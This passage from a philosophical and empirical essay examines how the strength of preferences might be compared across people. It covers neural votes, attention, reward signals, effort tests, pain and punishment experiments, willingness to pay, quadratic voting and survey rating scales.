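Tomasik says that the weight of a preference depends on both the winning side's percentage margin and the number of neurons voting. The vote to pull a hand out of hot water matters so much partly because a very large number of neurons send strong votes. Multiplying the two factors gives 10 percent of 1,000, or 100, for Ana and 80 percent of 100, or 80, for Ben, which are the same as their total margins. This makes sense within one brain, because a nearly unanimous vote among a few neurons about which shoe to put on first shouldn't outweigh a closer vote that involves much of the brain. But the number of neurons voting may differ between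 two brains for reasons unrelated to how much anyone cares.

Using totals to compare Ana and Ben would be justified if each unit in both brains contributed the same amount of whatever makes a preference strong, such as felt urgency. It is hard to see how anyone could show this, and one thought experiment counts against it. If a surgeon replaced every unit in Ben's brain with two units that always fire together, he would make the same choices as before, report the same feelings and be no harder to distract from the workshop. But his total margin would rise from 80 to 160, so if totals measure strength, he would now want the workshop twice as much as before, and more than Ana does. Someone could accept this and say that Ben would have twice as much feeling without being able to tell. Most people would probably conclude that the extra units had not made his preference any stronger.

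The share reading handles this case better, because Ben's share is 80 percent before and after the operation. This reading would be justified if a preference's strength depended on its role within the person's own mind. The division of signals described earlier gives this idea some support. Signals of 600 and 400 produce the same results as signals of 6 and 4, so if the rest of the brain receives only the results, the original size of the signals may not affect what a person feels or does.

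However, comparing shares between people assumes that everyone has the same total capacity for wanting. Suppose a drug dulls all of Ana's feelings for a month. The garden still wins the same share of her attention, since everything else has faded too, but afterwards she says that she hardly cared about anything that month. If we believe her, her preference weakened while its share stayed the same. If Ben has been like this all his life, comparing shares would exaggerate how much he wants the workshop. The surgeon's case and the drug case support opposite conclusions, and they differ in whether the person would notice a change. That suggests we should look for a total that rises and falls with felt urgency rather than one that counts neurons, but nobody has identified such a total.

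The same problem affects attention. If the garden takes up 30 percent of Ana's attention and the workshop takes up 20 percent of Ben's, her preference is stronger by share. If his capacity is twice hers, though, the workshop gets 40 units of attention and the garden gets 30, so his is stronger by amount. Psychologists might measure capacity by, for instance, counting how many things each person can keep track of at once. But someone who takes in more sights and sounds doesn't obviously want things more, so even if we measured capacity exactly, we wouldn't know whether to multiply each share by it.

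### Reward signals in place of attention

Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, bases comparisons between people on a different brain mechanism. He adopts the philosopher Tim Schroeder's theory of desire, which identifies desires with a system that drives learning. When someone finds out she has got what she wants, two structures deep in her brain release more dopamine than usual. This reward signal changes the strength of connections between neurons, and the stronger the desire, the more its signal can change them.

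The signal depends on what a person expected as well as what they want. Jack needs one more stamp to complete his collection. If he is sure that it will arrive tomorrow, its arrival may produce no signal, however much he wants it. To get a signal, an experimenter would have to convince him that he was unlikely to get the stamp and then hand it to him.

Comparing amounts of dopamine would still be a mistake because, as Vlaovic points out, an American football player who weighs over 150 kilograms may release more of it for a very weak desire than a small child does for a very strong one. He proposes measuring how much a signal can change neural connections, then placing the result on a scale from the weakest to the strongest signal that person's brain can produce. He compares these scales to two measuring sticks, 1 metre and 1.5 metres long, each with ten evenly spaced marks. In his example,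 Mary's signals can cause 1.5 times as much change as Jack's. If her desire for a postgraduate education is as strong as a desire of Jack's, both desires reach the same mark, hers on the long stick and his on the short one.

This is a version of the share reading. Vlaovic assumes that Jack's and Mary's desires are equal, which is what the example would need to prove. The same measurements would also fit the claim that Mary wants her education 1.5 times as much as Jack wants his stamp. The football player example shows that we need to correct for brain size, but, as with Gerasimou's ranks, the correction would also remove real differences in strength.

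Vlaovic argues that comparing the strength of preferences across people is possible in principle, but doubts that it could be done with the brain imaging of the time. His argument depends on Schroeder's theory, and he leaves unfinished his account of how to measure aversions because neuroscientists knew much less about punishment signals than about reward signals.

### Minds without limits, and plants

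A commenter on Bruers's post asks about AI systems that might work on many problems in parallel without restricting their focus. Such systems might not have attention in Graziano's sense, so their preferences would have no strength under Bruers's definition, which measures strength by competition for attention. The commenter finds it strange that our preferences should matter because of our cognitive limitations.

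Bruers replies that a limitation can lead to a valuable ability. He gives the example of animals that couldn't run fast enough to escape predators and developed wings, so birds can reasonably be said to fly because of that limitation. In his view, a system that can't focus lacks an ability that we have. Our brains also run many processes in parallel and still benefit from attention, so he thinks a powerful AI system would probably develop an attention schema too.

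The comparison with birds explains how attention might have arisen, but not why strength should depend on scarcity. Suppose Ana could concentrate fully on the garden, her job and her sister's illness all at once. Thinking about the garden would no longer displace other thoughts, yet she wouldn't want the garden any less. This is a serious problem if strength is the share of attention that a preference wins, but less serious if strength is the amount of amplification, because a mind with room for everything could still amplify some signals more than others.

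Plants raise the opposite difficulty, since they seem to weigh their needs without attention. Another commenter observes that a plant may tolerate drier soil if it gets enough light. Bruers accepts that a system can trade off goals in this way, but he distinguishes the weights in such trade-offs from strength, by which he means the amplification of a signal. The commenter replies that plants also regulate their signals, and cites a study of barley in which stress-related calcium signals varied with the type and dose of the stimulus and with the tissue.

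Bruers concedes that his idea is "incomplete or perhaps wrong". He suggests that a representation of attention may be what matters, but says he doesn't know why. Requiring such a representation would rule out the barley, but only by determining whose preferences count at all. We would still need to explain what makes one of those preferences stronger than another. If the answer is amplification, it has to be a kind that matters in people and not in plants.

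### Calm commitments

People seldom think about many of the things they care about most. A father may go through a working day without thinking of his daughter's safety, while a dripping tap bothers him for hours. If the strength of a preference were the amount of attention it receives, he would care more about the tap than about her safety.

Bruers's definition avoids this result because it refers to how much attention someone tends to give a preference when it is at stake. If the school rang to say that the daughter was missing, the father would forget the tap at once. Vlaovic makes a similar point about reward signals. A man who wants his wife to become prime minister still wants it while he is in a deep sleep, because his brain would respond if he learned that she had won.

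This reply doesn't help with commitments that stay calm even when they are at stake. In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, Watzl describes Christina, who passes a pastry shop on her way home. She has resolved to go for a run and then eat a salad, and she firmly believes she should, but the cookies in the window have a more powerful grip on her. Both options are at stake and she is aware of both. Measured by pull on attention, her desire for a cookie is strong and her commitment to the run is weak.

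Watzl argues that Christina can still resist by deliberately shifting her attention. In his view, attention is a separate factor that links a person's preferences to her actions, and she can use it to disconnect a preference from action without first getting rid of the preference. If he is right, Christina can give the cookies less attention while preferring them just as strongly. Measuring resistance to control avoids mistaking this drop in attention for a weaker preference, because the difficulty of looking away still reflects the pull of the cookies. However, it does not measure how much the run matters to her.

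Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, instead presents values as attention policies, which we can understand as settled ways of directing attention when making choices. Christina's commitment to her health might then consist in regularly considering how her choices affect it, even though the thought never grips her as the cookies do. Edelman uses this idea to rank options, not to measure strength. The number of choices a policy guides may not reflect its strength, since a minor rule about punctuality may guide someone's choices every day and a deep loyalty to a friend only once in ten years.

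## Effort and punishment as measures of strength

A commitment that rarely occupies someone's thoughts may still show in what she is willing to do for it. The father who forgets about his daughter's safety for most of the day would run across town to reach her, but he wouldn't do that to fix the dripping tap. In a more ordinary example from Burdman's *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Martha drives for three hours to see Maia briefly, and the natural explanation is that she wanted to see Maia very badly.

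Lewinsohn-Zamir (2009), in *Identifying Intense Preferences*, considers why courts and officials might look for such evidence. People who stand to gain may exaggerate when asked how much they care, and a test based on payment favours the rich. Willingness to give up time, effort or honour is harder to fake than words and depends less on wealth. But such tests use up part of what people gain. If the landlord made Ana and Ben dig for a week to prove how much they cared, both would lose the week, and only one would get anything in return. Lewinsohn-Zamir therefore prefers signs that require no extra sacrifice, such as whether people already possess the thing or can give good reasons for wanting it.

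Effort measures the strength of a preference only if we know the most a person would do to satisfy it. Suppose Ana walks 4 km to a shop for a book. This shows that the book is worth at least a 4 km walk to her, but she might have walked 9 km if the shop had been further away.

### Working until the reward isn't worth it

Progressive-ratio tests increase the work required for a reward step by step. The most work that the subject does for a single reward is its breakpoint. Researchers have used these tests with rats, mice, pigeons, monkeys and people.

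Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, trained 24 rats to touch a screen for food pellets. For half of the rats, the number of touches required for each pellet rose in equal steps (1, 5, 9, 13 and so on). For the others, it rose in growing steps (1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and so on). A session ended after 45 minutes, or sooner if the rat went three minutes without touching the screen. A rat that made 13 touches for one pellet but gave up before completing 17 for the next had a breakpoint of 13.

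The breakpoints changed as a measure of wanting should. They were higher when each completed step earned three pellets instead of one, and lower when the rats had eaten freely for an hour beforehand. However, with three pellets on offer, 14 of the 24 rats were still working when the 45 minutes ran out, so their breakpoints depended partly on how fast they worked, and their true limits may have been higher.

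A drug's effect on ability is easy to mistake for an effect on wanting. Raclopride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, lowered the breakpoint. But at the higher dose, rats on the equal-step schedule also touched blank parts of the screen, which never earned them anything, about half as often. The drug may therefore have made the rats less active in general. A rat that finds every movement harder will give up sooner even if it wants the food as much as before.

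Individuals can differ greatly in how hard they work for the same thing. *Altered gating of Kv1.4 in the nucleus accumbens suppresses motivation for reward* describes 111 rats that pressed a lever for sucrose. The quarter that worked hardest reached an average breakpoint of 270.4 presses, 4.7 times the average of 57.4 for the quarter that worked least. But each pellet required more presses than the last, so the hardest-working quarter earned only about 1.8 times as many pellets (19.25 compared with 10.9). Both ratios describe the same sessions, and the presses don't show which of them, if either, is the ratio between the strengths of the rats' preferences.

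*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* warns that breakpoints for different rewards are not comparable, and that even those for the same reward are often hard to compare between studies. For example, each dose of a stimulant drug may make the animal more active, and so affect how much it then works.

It can also be unclear what the subject is working for. *Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors* reports an experiment in which rats could earn the same food pellets from two levers, one of which also triggered stimulation of a pathway in the brain. The rats worked much harder at the lever that triggered stimulation. Perhaps the stimulation made them want the pellets more, or perhaps they wanted the stimulation itself.

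### Four kilometres and two

A person can have a stronger preference for something than someone who would walk further for it. Suppose Ana would walk at most 4 km for a book and Ben at most 2 km, but Ben has a bad knee, so walking a kilometre is three times as hard for him as for her. If a kilometre takes Ana 1 unit of effort, she would give up 4 units for the book and Ben would give up 2 × 3 = 6, so his preference is stronger.

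The correction is reasonable, but "three times" is already a comparison between people. Let *a* be the burden of walking a kilometre for Ana and *b* the burden for Ben. At the longest distance each would walk for the book, the burden of the walk equals the value of the book, so the book is worth 4*a* to Ana and 2*b* to Ben. Ben's preference is stronger if *b*/*a* is greater than 2, but we can't determine from the two distances whether it is. To compare how much the book matters to Ana and Ben, we first have to compare how burdensome walking is for each of them.

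Physical measurements don't remove the problem. Researchers might find that Ben uses 1.5 times as much energy per kilometre, but they still wouldn't know how bad using that energy is for each of them. Time has the same problem, because giving up an hour is worse for someone with two jobs than for someone with a free afternoon.

We could ask them both to rate how hard the walk is from 0 to 10, but then we would have to assume that equal ratings mean equal burdens. Such ratings may also depend on the prize. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* paired running routes on a treadmill with different payments. The researchers predicted that people would expect a better-paid route to take less energy, but the more valuable goals seemed to require more effort. If Ben rates the walk as harder partly because he wants the book, correcting for his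 rating counts his desire twice.

Distances can still be useful evidence, because a rough estimate of *b*/*a* may be enough, as it was for the multiplier on Ben's utilities. If Ana and Ben are equally fit and equally busy, it is hard to believe that walking a kilometre is more than twice as burdensome for him as for her, so Ana probably wants the book more. If she would walk 40 km and he would still walk only 2, the ratio would have to be above 20 for Ben to want it more. But these judgements assume that similar people find walking similarly burdensome, and measuring more walks can't justify it.

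### Pain as the price

Pain might seem a better unit than distance, because nearly everyone wants to avoid it and an experimenter can adjust it to each person. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) adjusted electric shocks this way. Participants rated shocks of various currents on a ten-point scale, and the experimenters then chose the currents each person had rated 5 and 8.

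Forty-seven people decided how to divide 24 shocks between themselves and a stranger. The computer proposed a division, such as 18 for the decider and 6 for the stranger, and the decider could accept it or move six shocks from one person to the other. On average, deciders gave the stranger 12.16 shocks, which was not significantly different from half. But 15 of the 47 took more than half themselves.

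Twenty-five of these people later made similar choices about money. In one version, the decider and the other person had each won £24 but together owed £24, and the decider divided the debt. On average, the 25 deciders gave the other person £12.98 of the debt but only 11.98 of the shocks, so they were more generous about pain than about money.

Story and colleagues explain the choices with a model in which the decider adds up the harm to both people but multiplies the stranger's harm by a weight, κ. In the model, each extra shock does more harm than the one before. For example, if harm equals the square of the number of shocks, giving all 24 to one person does 576 units of harm, while giving each person 12 does 288. A decider with a κ of 1 would therefore split the shocks equally, and one with a κ of 1.17 would keep about 13 if she could divide them freely. The average κ was 1.17 for pain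 and 0.81 for money, although the figure for pain was not reliably different from 1.

We can't use κ to find out how much the stranger wants to avoid pain. Suppose Ana divides the shocks between herself and a stranger, Ben, and her κ is 1. She may think that a shock is equally bad for both of them and care about him as much as about herself. But she would make the same choices if she thought that it was twice as bad for Ben and cared half as much about him. Matching the shocks to each person's ratings doesn't solve this, since a shock that Ben rates at 8 might hurt him less than one that Ana rates at 5.

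The circumstances of a penalty also affect how much it hurts. In a later part of the experiment, 25 receivers actually got some of the shocks. They rated a set of six shocks 0.645 points lower on the ten-point scale when they believed the other person had chosen to take the remaining 18 than when they believed chance had decided.

People who set penalties for others often try to account for how much a penalty will hurt each person. In Montag and Tremewan (2020), *Let the punishment fit the criminal*, participants first decided what share of their earnings to give to charity. They then earned money by moving sliders on a screen to the exact middle, and revealed how much they would pay to avoid more of this tedious task. Other participants saw the results and could punish each donation decision, in one version with a fine of up to €5 and in another with up to 100 more sliders. These punishers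 tended to fine wealthier people more, and to assign more sliders to people who would pay less to avoid them.

The range of punishments on offer apparently guided the punishers' choices, and they did not seem to aim at a fixed amount of suffering. Fines and slider tasks were about equally severe as a share of the maximum allowed, but when Montag and Tremewan converted the slider tasks into money, the fines were harsher. This makes it hard to infer the strength of a punisher's feelings from the size of a punishment.

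### Paying to punish

What a person gives up to punish someone might also show how strongly she wanted what that person took from her. If Ben digs up Ana's seedlings and she gives up £10 to make him lose £30, the £10 might show how much she minded. This works only if she is punishing him because he thwarted her, and if she would pay more had the seedlings mattered more to her.

Much of the evidence on costly punishment comes from the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. *Follow the heart or the head?* notes that responders are likely to reject offers of around 20 percent. A responder who rejects €2 out of €10 gives up €2 to make the proposer lose €8.

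A variant called the impunity game can test whether responders want to make the proposer lose. In it, a rejection costs the responder her share but leaves the proposer's untouched. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* reports that people rejected unfair offers less often in this version, so the power to punish accounts for some of the rejections in the ordinary game.

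That still doesn't show why they want to punish. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* describes an earlier comparison between the Ultimatum Game and a game in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Some of the people who punished unfair offers were altruistic when they divided the money themselves, while others were selfish, so their rejections can't all have come from a commitment to fairness, even though they looked the same. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that a group of extraordinarily altruistic adults punished no more often than other people.

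People also punish when nobody has thwarted them. Montag and Tremewan review experiments in which bystanders punished others for unfairness or lying, and others in which players punished people for cooperating. In experiments by Civai, Capraro and Polonio, people who could choose what to look at preferred to see the offender's payoff and then punished. When the experimenters showed them the victim's payoff instead, they no longer preferred to punish. A neighbour who doesn't care about gardens might therefore pay as much as Ana to punish Ben, and might stop wanting to punish him if someone drew attention to Ana's loss instead of Ben's gain.

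### The speed of a refusal

Speed of movement is another measure, and it doesn't require the person to give anything up. People usually respond sooner and move faster for a better reward, and researchers call this combination vigour. In *The Vigor of Punishment*, Pansardi, Cavallo and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when people turn down a reward to punish someone.

*Decoding social decisions from movement kinematics* describes a version of the Ultimatum Game in which responders answered with a physical movement. Twenty people responded to offers of €1 to €5 from a pot of €10 by reaching for and lifting one of two cylinders, labelled "accept" and "reject". The experimenters swapped the cylinders between sessions so that the direction of the reach couldn't explain the results.

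Pansardi and colleagues found that people moved more vigorously when accepting larger offers and when rejecting smaller ones. They moved most vigorously to reject the worst offers. In a second study, the vigour of a punishment depended on the cost to the other person divided by the cost to the punisher. Neither cost explained it alone.

This ratio also fits the first result, because the lower the offer, the more the proposer loses for each euro the responder gives up by rejecting it. If the pot is €10, rejecting an offer of €1 costs the responder €1 and the proposer €9, a ratio of 9. Rejecting an offer of €4 costs the responder €4 and the proposer €6, a ratio of 1.5.

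So a vigorous movement can reflect a strong preference for an offer or a strong preference for punishing whoever made it, and we need to know what the person is trying to do before we can interpret it. Vigour also doesn't always match how much a person is willing to give up. Suppose Ana can pay £1 to make Ben lose £3, or £10 to make him lose £30. The ratio is 3 in both cases, so if the finding holds for these amounts, she should move about equally fast, although only someone who minded a great deal would pay £10. Comparing Ana's speed with Ben's would raise the same difficulty as comparing their walks, because some people move faster than others regardless of what they want.

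### Effort that misstates strength

All these measures assume that people do more for what they want more. Philosophers call a strict version of this assumption proportionalism, the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, rejects it, partly on the grounds that severe depression can suppress the force with which desires move a person without weakening the desires themselves. A depressed mother who can't get out of bed for her son's school play may still want very much to be there. Mariqueo-Russell thinks the opposite can happen in self-sacrifice, when an altruistic desire moves someone more than its strength warrants and she gives up something she wants more.

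Someone who defines strength as a disposition to act would have to say that the mother hardly wants to see the play, but few people who know her would accept that.

A paralysed woman may be desperately thirsty and still have a breakpoint of zero for water because she cannot press a lever. An experimenter could let her respond by blinking, but we would need to know how many of her blinks equal one of Ben's lever presses. Fatigue causes a milder version of this problem. Ana might walk 4 km for the book on Sunday but refuse to walk 1 km for it after a night shift.

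The effort a person will make also depends on how likely they think it is to succeed. Suppose Ben's limit is 2 km because he thinks there is only an even chance that the shop has the book. If he values a gamble at its expected utility, an even chance of the book is worth 2 km to him, so the book itself is worth 4 km, twice what his limit suggests. Beliefs can also change how a desire feels. Burdman cites an experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected to be able to smoke soon, and suggests that the desire itself was no stronger.

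Habit, self-control and reflexes can all produce more effort than the strength of a preference would suggest, and a lack of self-control can produce less. Ana may walk to the bookshop every Saturday out of habit, without much wanting anything in it. A disciplined person may run 10 km to keep a resolution that she barely cares about. Someone with less self-control may never start a project he longs to finish. And when a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks quickly and forcefully, although the patient has no preference about where it goes.

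A single test can also miss how long a desire lasts and how often it returns. Burdman argues that both are dimensions of its strength, alongside how it feels and how much it motivates. Ben might dig all Saturday for a workshop he has forgotten by Monday, while Ana might dig for only an hour but want the garden again every spring for ten years.

### Comparing one person's efforts

We can use effort to compare the strength of one person's preferences without knowing how hard walking a kilometre is for her compared with other people. If Ana would walk up to 4 km for a book but only 2 km for a loaf of bread, and she is equally rested and equally sure of finding each, she wants the book more.

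If a woman will walk at most two kilometres for bread and four for a book, she doesn't necessarily want the book twice as much. Suppose the first two kilometres take 1 unit of effort each and the next two take 2 units each because she is getting tired. The bread is then worth 2 units of effort to her and the book 6, so she wants the book three times as much. Her limits show only which she wants more, unless we also know how effort increases with distance.

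Several checks can expose a bad reading even when only one person is involved. In Story and colleagues' experiment, for example, the stranger started with an average of 15 shocks when deciders could only take shocks from the stranger, and 9 when they could only give shocks away. If deciders had moved toward equality whenever possible, both averages would have ended at 12, but strangers ended up with more shocks when they had started with more. So the pain that deciders accepted depended on where they started as well as on what they wanted. The table lists this check with others.

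| Possible error | Check | Result that suggests an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or fatigue | Record movements that earn nothing | They rise or fall along with the work for the reward |
| Habit | Let the person have plenty of the reward beforehand | She works as hard as before |
| Reflex | Offer a reward for holding still | The movement doesn't change |
| Doubt about success | Guarantee the reward | She does more for it |
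| A cap on effort or penalties | Raise the cap | Her limit rises with it |
| Attachment to the starting point | Start from the opposite division | Her final choice shifts toward the new start |
| Punishment driven by norms | Let someone with nothing at stake punish | The bystander pays as much as she does |

Using several kinds of effort is another safeguard. If Ana would walk further, dig longer and keep her hand in cold water longer for the garden than for the shed, a sore leg or a dislike of digging can't explain the result. If the three tests give conflicting results, at least one is measuring something other than how much she wants each option.

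## Money, vote budgets and survey ratings as measures of strength

Governments and pollsters can't ask a whole population to walk or dig for what it wants, so they usually ask people to name a price, divide a limited number of votes between issues, or choose a number on a scale. A pound or a point may mean much more to one person than to another, so identical answers may not reflect equally strong preferences.

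### What a payment shows

A person's willingness to pay for something is the largest sum she would give up to get it. The price she actually pays is only a lower limit. If Ana buys a rose bush for £15 but would have paid up to £40, the £25 difference is her consumer surplus, which can't be worked out from the price alone. Researchers who want to know the maximum often have to ask. In contingent valuation surveys, they ask people how much extra they would pay in taxes, bills or donations for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river.

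Economists use such sums to judge policies. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a change is efficient if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. Lewinsohn-Zamir describes this criterion as the standard of efficiency in the economic analysis of law. If Ben values getting the workshop instead of the garden at £1,000, and Ana values getting the garden instead of the workshop at £100, the criterion favours the workshop.

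Suppose, however, that Ana has £10,000 and Ben has £1,000,000, and that each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth. On this function, losing 1 percent of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. The two payments would cost them the following amounts of utility:

- Ana: ln(10,000) − ln(9,900) ≈ 0.0101
- Ben: ln(1,000,000) − ln(999,000) ≈ 0.0010

Ben's payment is ten times Ana's, but his sacrifice is about a tenth of hers. He would have to pay £10,000 to match it.

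This correction works only if Ana and Ben share the same function. If Ben's utility were 20 times the logarithm of his wealth, he would make the same choices, but giving up his £1,000 would lower his utility by 0.0200, about twice Ana's sacrifice. Lewinsohn-Zamir accepts that people may differ in how much they get out of money, but relies on the usual view that similar functions are the most plausible general assumption, since we can't find out who differs from whom. That is a reasonable default for a law covering millions of people, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about two particular neighbours.

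Payments are more informative about one person's preferences, at least when the payments are small. On the logarithmic function, paying £200 lowers Ana's utility by 0.0202, almost exactly twice the loss from paying £100. If she would pay £200 to turn the bare courtyard into a garden and £100 to put a bicycle shed there, she wants the garden about twice as much. With large sums, the loss grows faster than the payment. Paying £5,000 would halve her wealth and lower her utility by 0.693, which is 69 times the loss from paying £100, although the payment is only 50 times as large.

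People often demand far more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, even when they answer honestly. Lewinsohn-Zamir cites estimates that the selling price can be four to sixteen times the buying price, and sometimes up to twenty. The usual explanation is that people dislike losses, and the gap shrinks when they have a good substitute. In one experiment with ice hockey tickets, it was considerably smaller when people could follow the game live on television or radio. Ana's budget may also contribute, because she can't pay more than she has but can demand any price she likes. A landlord who asks what she would pay for a new garden will therefore hear a lower figure than one who asks what she would accept to lose an existing one.

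### A fixed budget of votes

If everyone gets the same number of credits to spend on votes, Ben's wealth no longer gives him an advantage. In quadratic voting, *v* votes on an issue cost *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

The rising price encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose Ana has 100 credits to spend on two courtyard proposals, which she values at 3 and 4. Suppose also that every vote is equally likely to change the result, whichever proposal it is for. If votes cost one credit each, she would do best to spend all 100 credits on the second proposal, and we would learn only which one she cares about more.

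With quadratic prices, she chooses *x* votes for the first proposal and *y* for the second to maximize 3*x* + 4*y*, while *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 100. Adding a little to *x* or *y* takes credits in proportion to its current size, so her total is highest when she spends the whole budget and 3/*x* equals 4/*y*. This gives 6 votes and 8 votes, which use 36 + 64 = 100 credits and give her a total of 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Seven votes on each would use 98 credits and give her 49.

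Ben values the same proposals at 30 and 40. He votes exactly as Ana does, because casting 6 and 8 votes gives him a total of 500, while casting 7 and 7 gives him 490. His ballot shows that he wants the second proposal a third more than the first, but not that he wants both ten times as much as she does. A fixed budget in effect normalises preferences, so it reveals their relative strength within a person but removes overall differences between people. If Ben could buy votes with money instead, he could express how much he cares overall, but he could also buy more votes just because he is rich.

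The number of votes Ana casts for a proposal also depends on what else is on the ballot. If the landlord adds a third proposal that she values at 12, her best choice is to cast about 2.3, 3.1 and 9.2 votes for the three proposals, in order, if she can buy fractions of a vote. Her votes for the first proposal fall from 6 to 2.3, although she wants it as much as before.

Her votes also depend on how she expects others to vote. If she thinks a vote on the first proposal is twice as likely to change the result as a vote on the second, she should vote as if she valued them at 6 and 4, which gives about 8.3 and 5.5 votes. This reverses the order of the two proposals, though her preferences haven't changed. People have no such reason to adjust their votes in an opinion survey, where the votes decide nothing, but they also have less reason to think hard about their answers.

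Legislators have long used a less formal version of the same idea. Under simple majority rule, a nearly indifferent majority can defeat a minority that cares deeply. Lewinsohn-Zamir describes how logrolling, or trading votes, can help that minority. If Ana supports Ben on the bicycle rack in return for his support on the garden, she gives up something she wants less for something she wants more. The trade shows which issue matters more to her, but not whether she cares about the garden more than Ben does.

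### Testing votes against ratings

To find out whether vote budgets identify people who care better than ordinary survey questions do, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran a randomised experiment with 3,551 American adults in October 2018. Everyone gave opinions on the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall, abortion and the minimum wage, by one of three methods:

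- **Agreement scale.** People said whether they favoured or opposed a policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
- **Agreement and importance.** People also rated how important the issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- **Quadratic voting.** People had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies.

Cavaillé and colleagues define strength by behaviour. On their definition, the more strongly someone prefers a policy to the status quo, the more likely she is to take costly action for it. They therefore checked whether the answers predicted what people did. Respondents knew that 40 of them would win $100 in a lottery, and they could promise part of the prize to one of four campaign groups, which worked for or against gun control or immigration. They would keep the rest. (Rules on research funds later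 prevented the donations, so the winners received the full $100.)

Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents did two more tasks. They could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters they wrote. They also decided how much lottery money to give to a stranger. They then learned that the stranger had supported immigration and opposed gun control, and they could change the amount. Few respondents shared both of those positions, so most had to decide which issue mattered more to them.

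For each method, the researchers estimated how much behaviour differed between people at the bottom and the top of the scale. A larger difference means the method is better at separating people who act from people who don't. The table gives each method's improvement over the agreement scale in standard deviations, a measure of how much the behaviour typically varies between people. Standard errors are in brackets. Chance could easily explain an improvement of less than about twice its standard error.

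| Behaviour | Agreement and importance | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.24) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Money taken from the stranger, in dollars | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.46 (0.34) |
| Money taken from the stranger, as a share of the gift | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.98 (0.37) |

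For gun control donations, 0.59 standard deviations is about $20. Quadratic voting did clearly better than the agreement scale on four of the six measures. Cavaillé and colleagues write that it at least doubled the scale's estimate on every follow-up task, but this claim is hard to reconcile with an improvement of 0.03 for the minimum wage letter. Quadratic voting's advantage over the importance question is less certain, because in direct comparisons the difference was more than twice its standard error only for gun control donations.

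The vote budget erases overall differences between people but still predicted their behaviour better than the agreement scale, probably because the scale loses even more information. Most respondents chose the strongest support for gun control on the scale, so people who cared deeply and people who merely agreed gave the same answer. Some may have been following their party's line. The vote budget made respondents prioritise, and those who donated less also tended to cast fewer votes.

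The extra detail can change what researchers conclude about public opinion. On the agreement scale, most men and women strongly supported equal pay for the same work. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they cast for the policy. A researcher using only the agreement scale might have concluded that personal interest hardly matters.

Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. Respondents had to watch a 90-second video about it, and 6 percent of them dropped out, compared with 1 percent for the other methods. Cavaillé and colleagues add that the answers became noisier as they became more informative, perhaps because the budget was too small for some people and too large for others.

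The experiment shows that votes help predict who will act, but not that equal votes mean equal strength of preference. A wealthy respondent can give away $20 of a prize more easily than a poor one, and a fluent writer can fill a page with less effort. Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two people who both cast three votes for a policy care about it equally, and note that people may also differ in what they mean by "extremely important".

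### What a point on a scale means

Ratings are cheap to collect and don't favour the rich. Surveys of well-being typically ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. One version, collected in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), asks people to place themselves on a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you". *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers use such ratings to learn about preferences when they have no data on choices. Surveys could also ask people to rate options directly. If Ana rates the courtyard 7 with a garden and 5 with a workshop, the 2-point gap is a measure of how much more she wants the garden.

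Comparing Ana's gap with Ben's requires two assumptions, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* treats as separate problems. Ana's 6 must mean the same as Ben's 6, and the step from 5 to 6 must be as large as the step from 8 to 9. The first assumption is doubtful because the ladder question defines the top step as the best life possible for the person answering. If Ana can imagine a much better life than Ben can, each of her steps may represent a larger improvement.

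The 2025 study focuses on whether the steps on a scale are equal. Its experiments suggest that people depart only mildly from equal steps, but even mild departures could matter. When the researchers recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers, the direction of an effect on satisfaction usually stayed the same, but its size relative to other effects often changed. If each step on a scale were 10 percent larger than the one below, someone who moved from 7 to 9 would gain about a third more than someone who moved from 4 to 6, although both moved 2 points. This is a serious problem for measuring strength, which depends on the size of such gaps.

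Some people also use only part of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who answer life satisfaction questions with just a few values, such as 0, 5 and 10. If Ben answers this way, a small improvement in the courtyard may leave his answer at 5, and a slightly larger one may move it to 10. Less educated people and, to a lesser extent, poorer people are more likely to answer this way, so the errors don't cancel out. Barrington-Leigh found that these errors had led researchers to underestimate how much extra income adds to satisfaction.

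### Correcting for how people use scales

One way to detect differences in scale use is to ask everyone to rate the same thing. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave calibration questions with the same objective answer for everybody to about 3,350 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers differed substantially in how they used the scales, and these differences were related to demographic characteristics.

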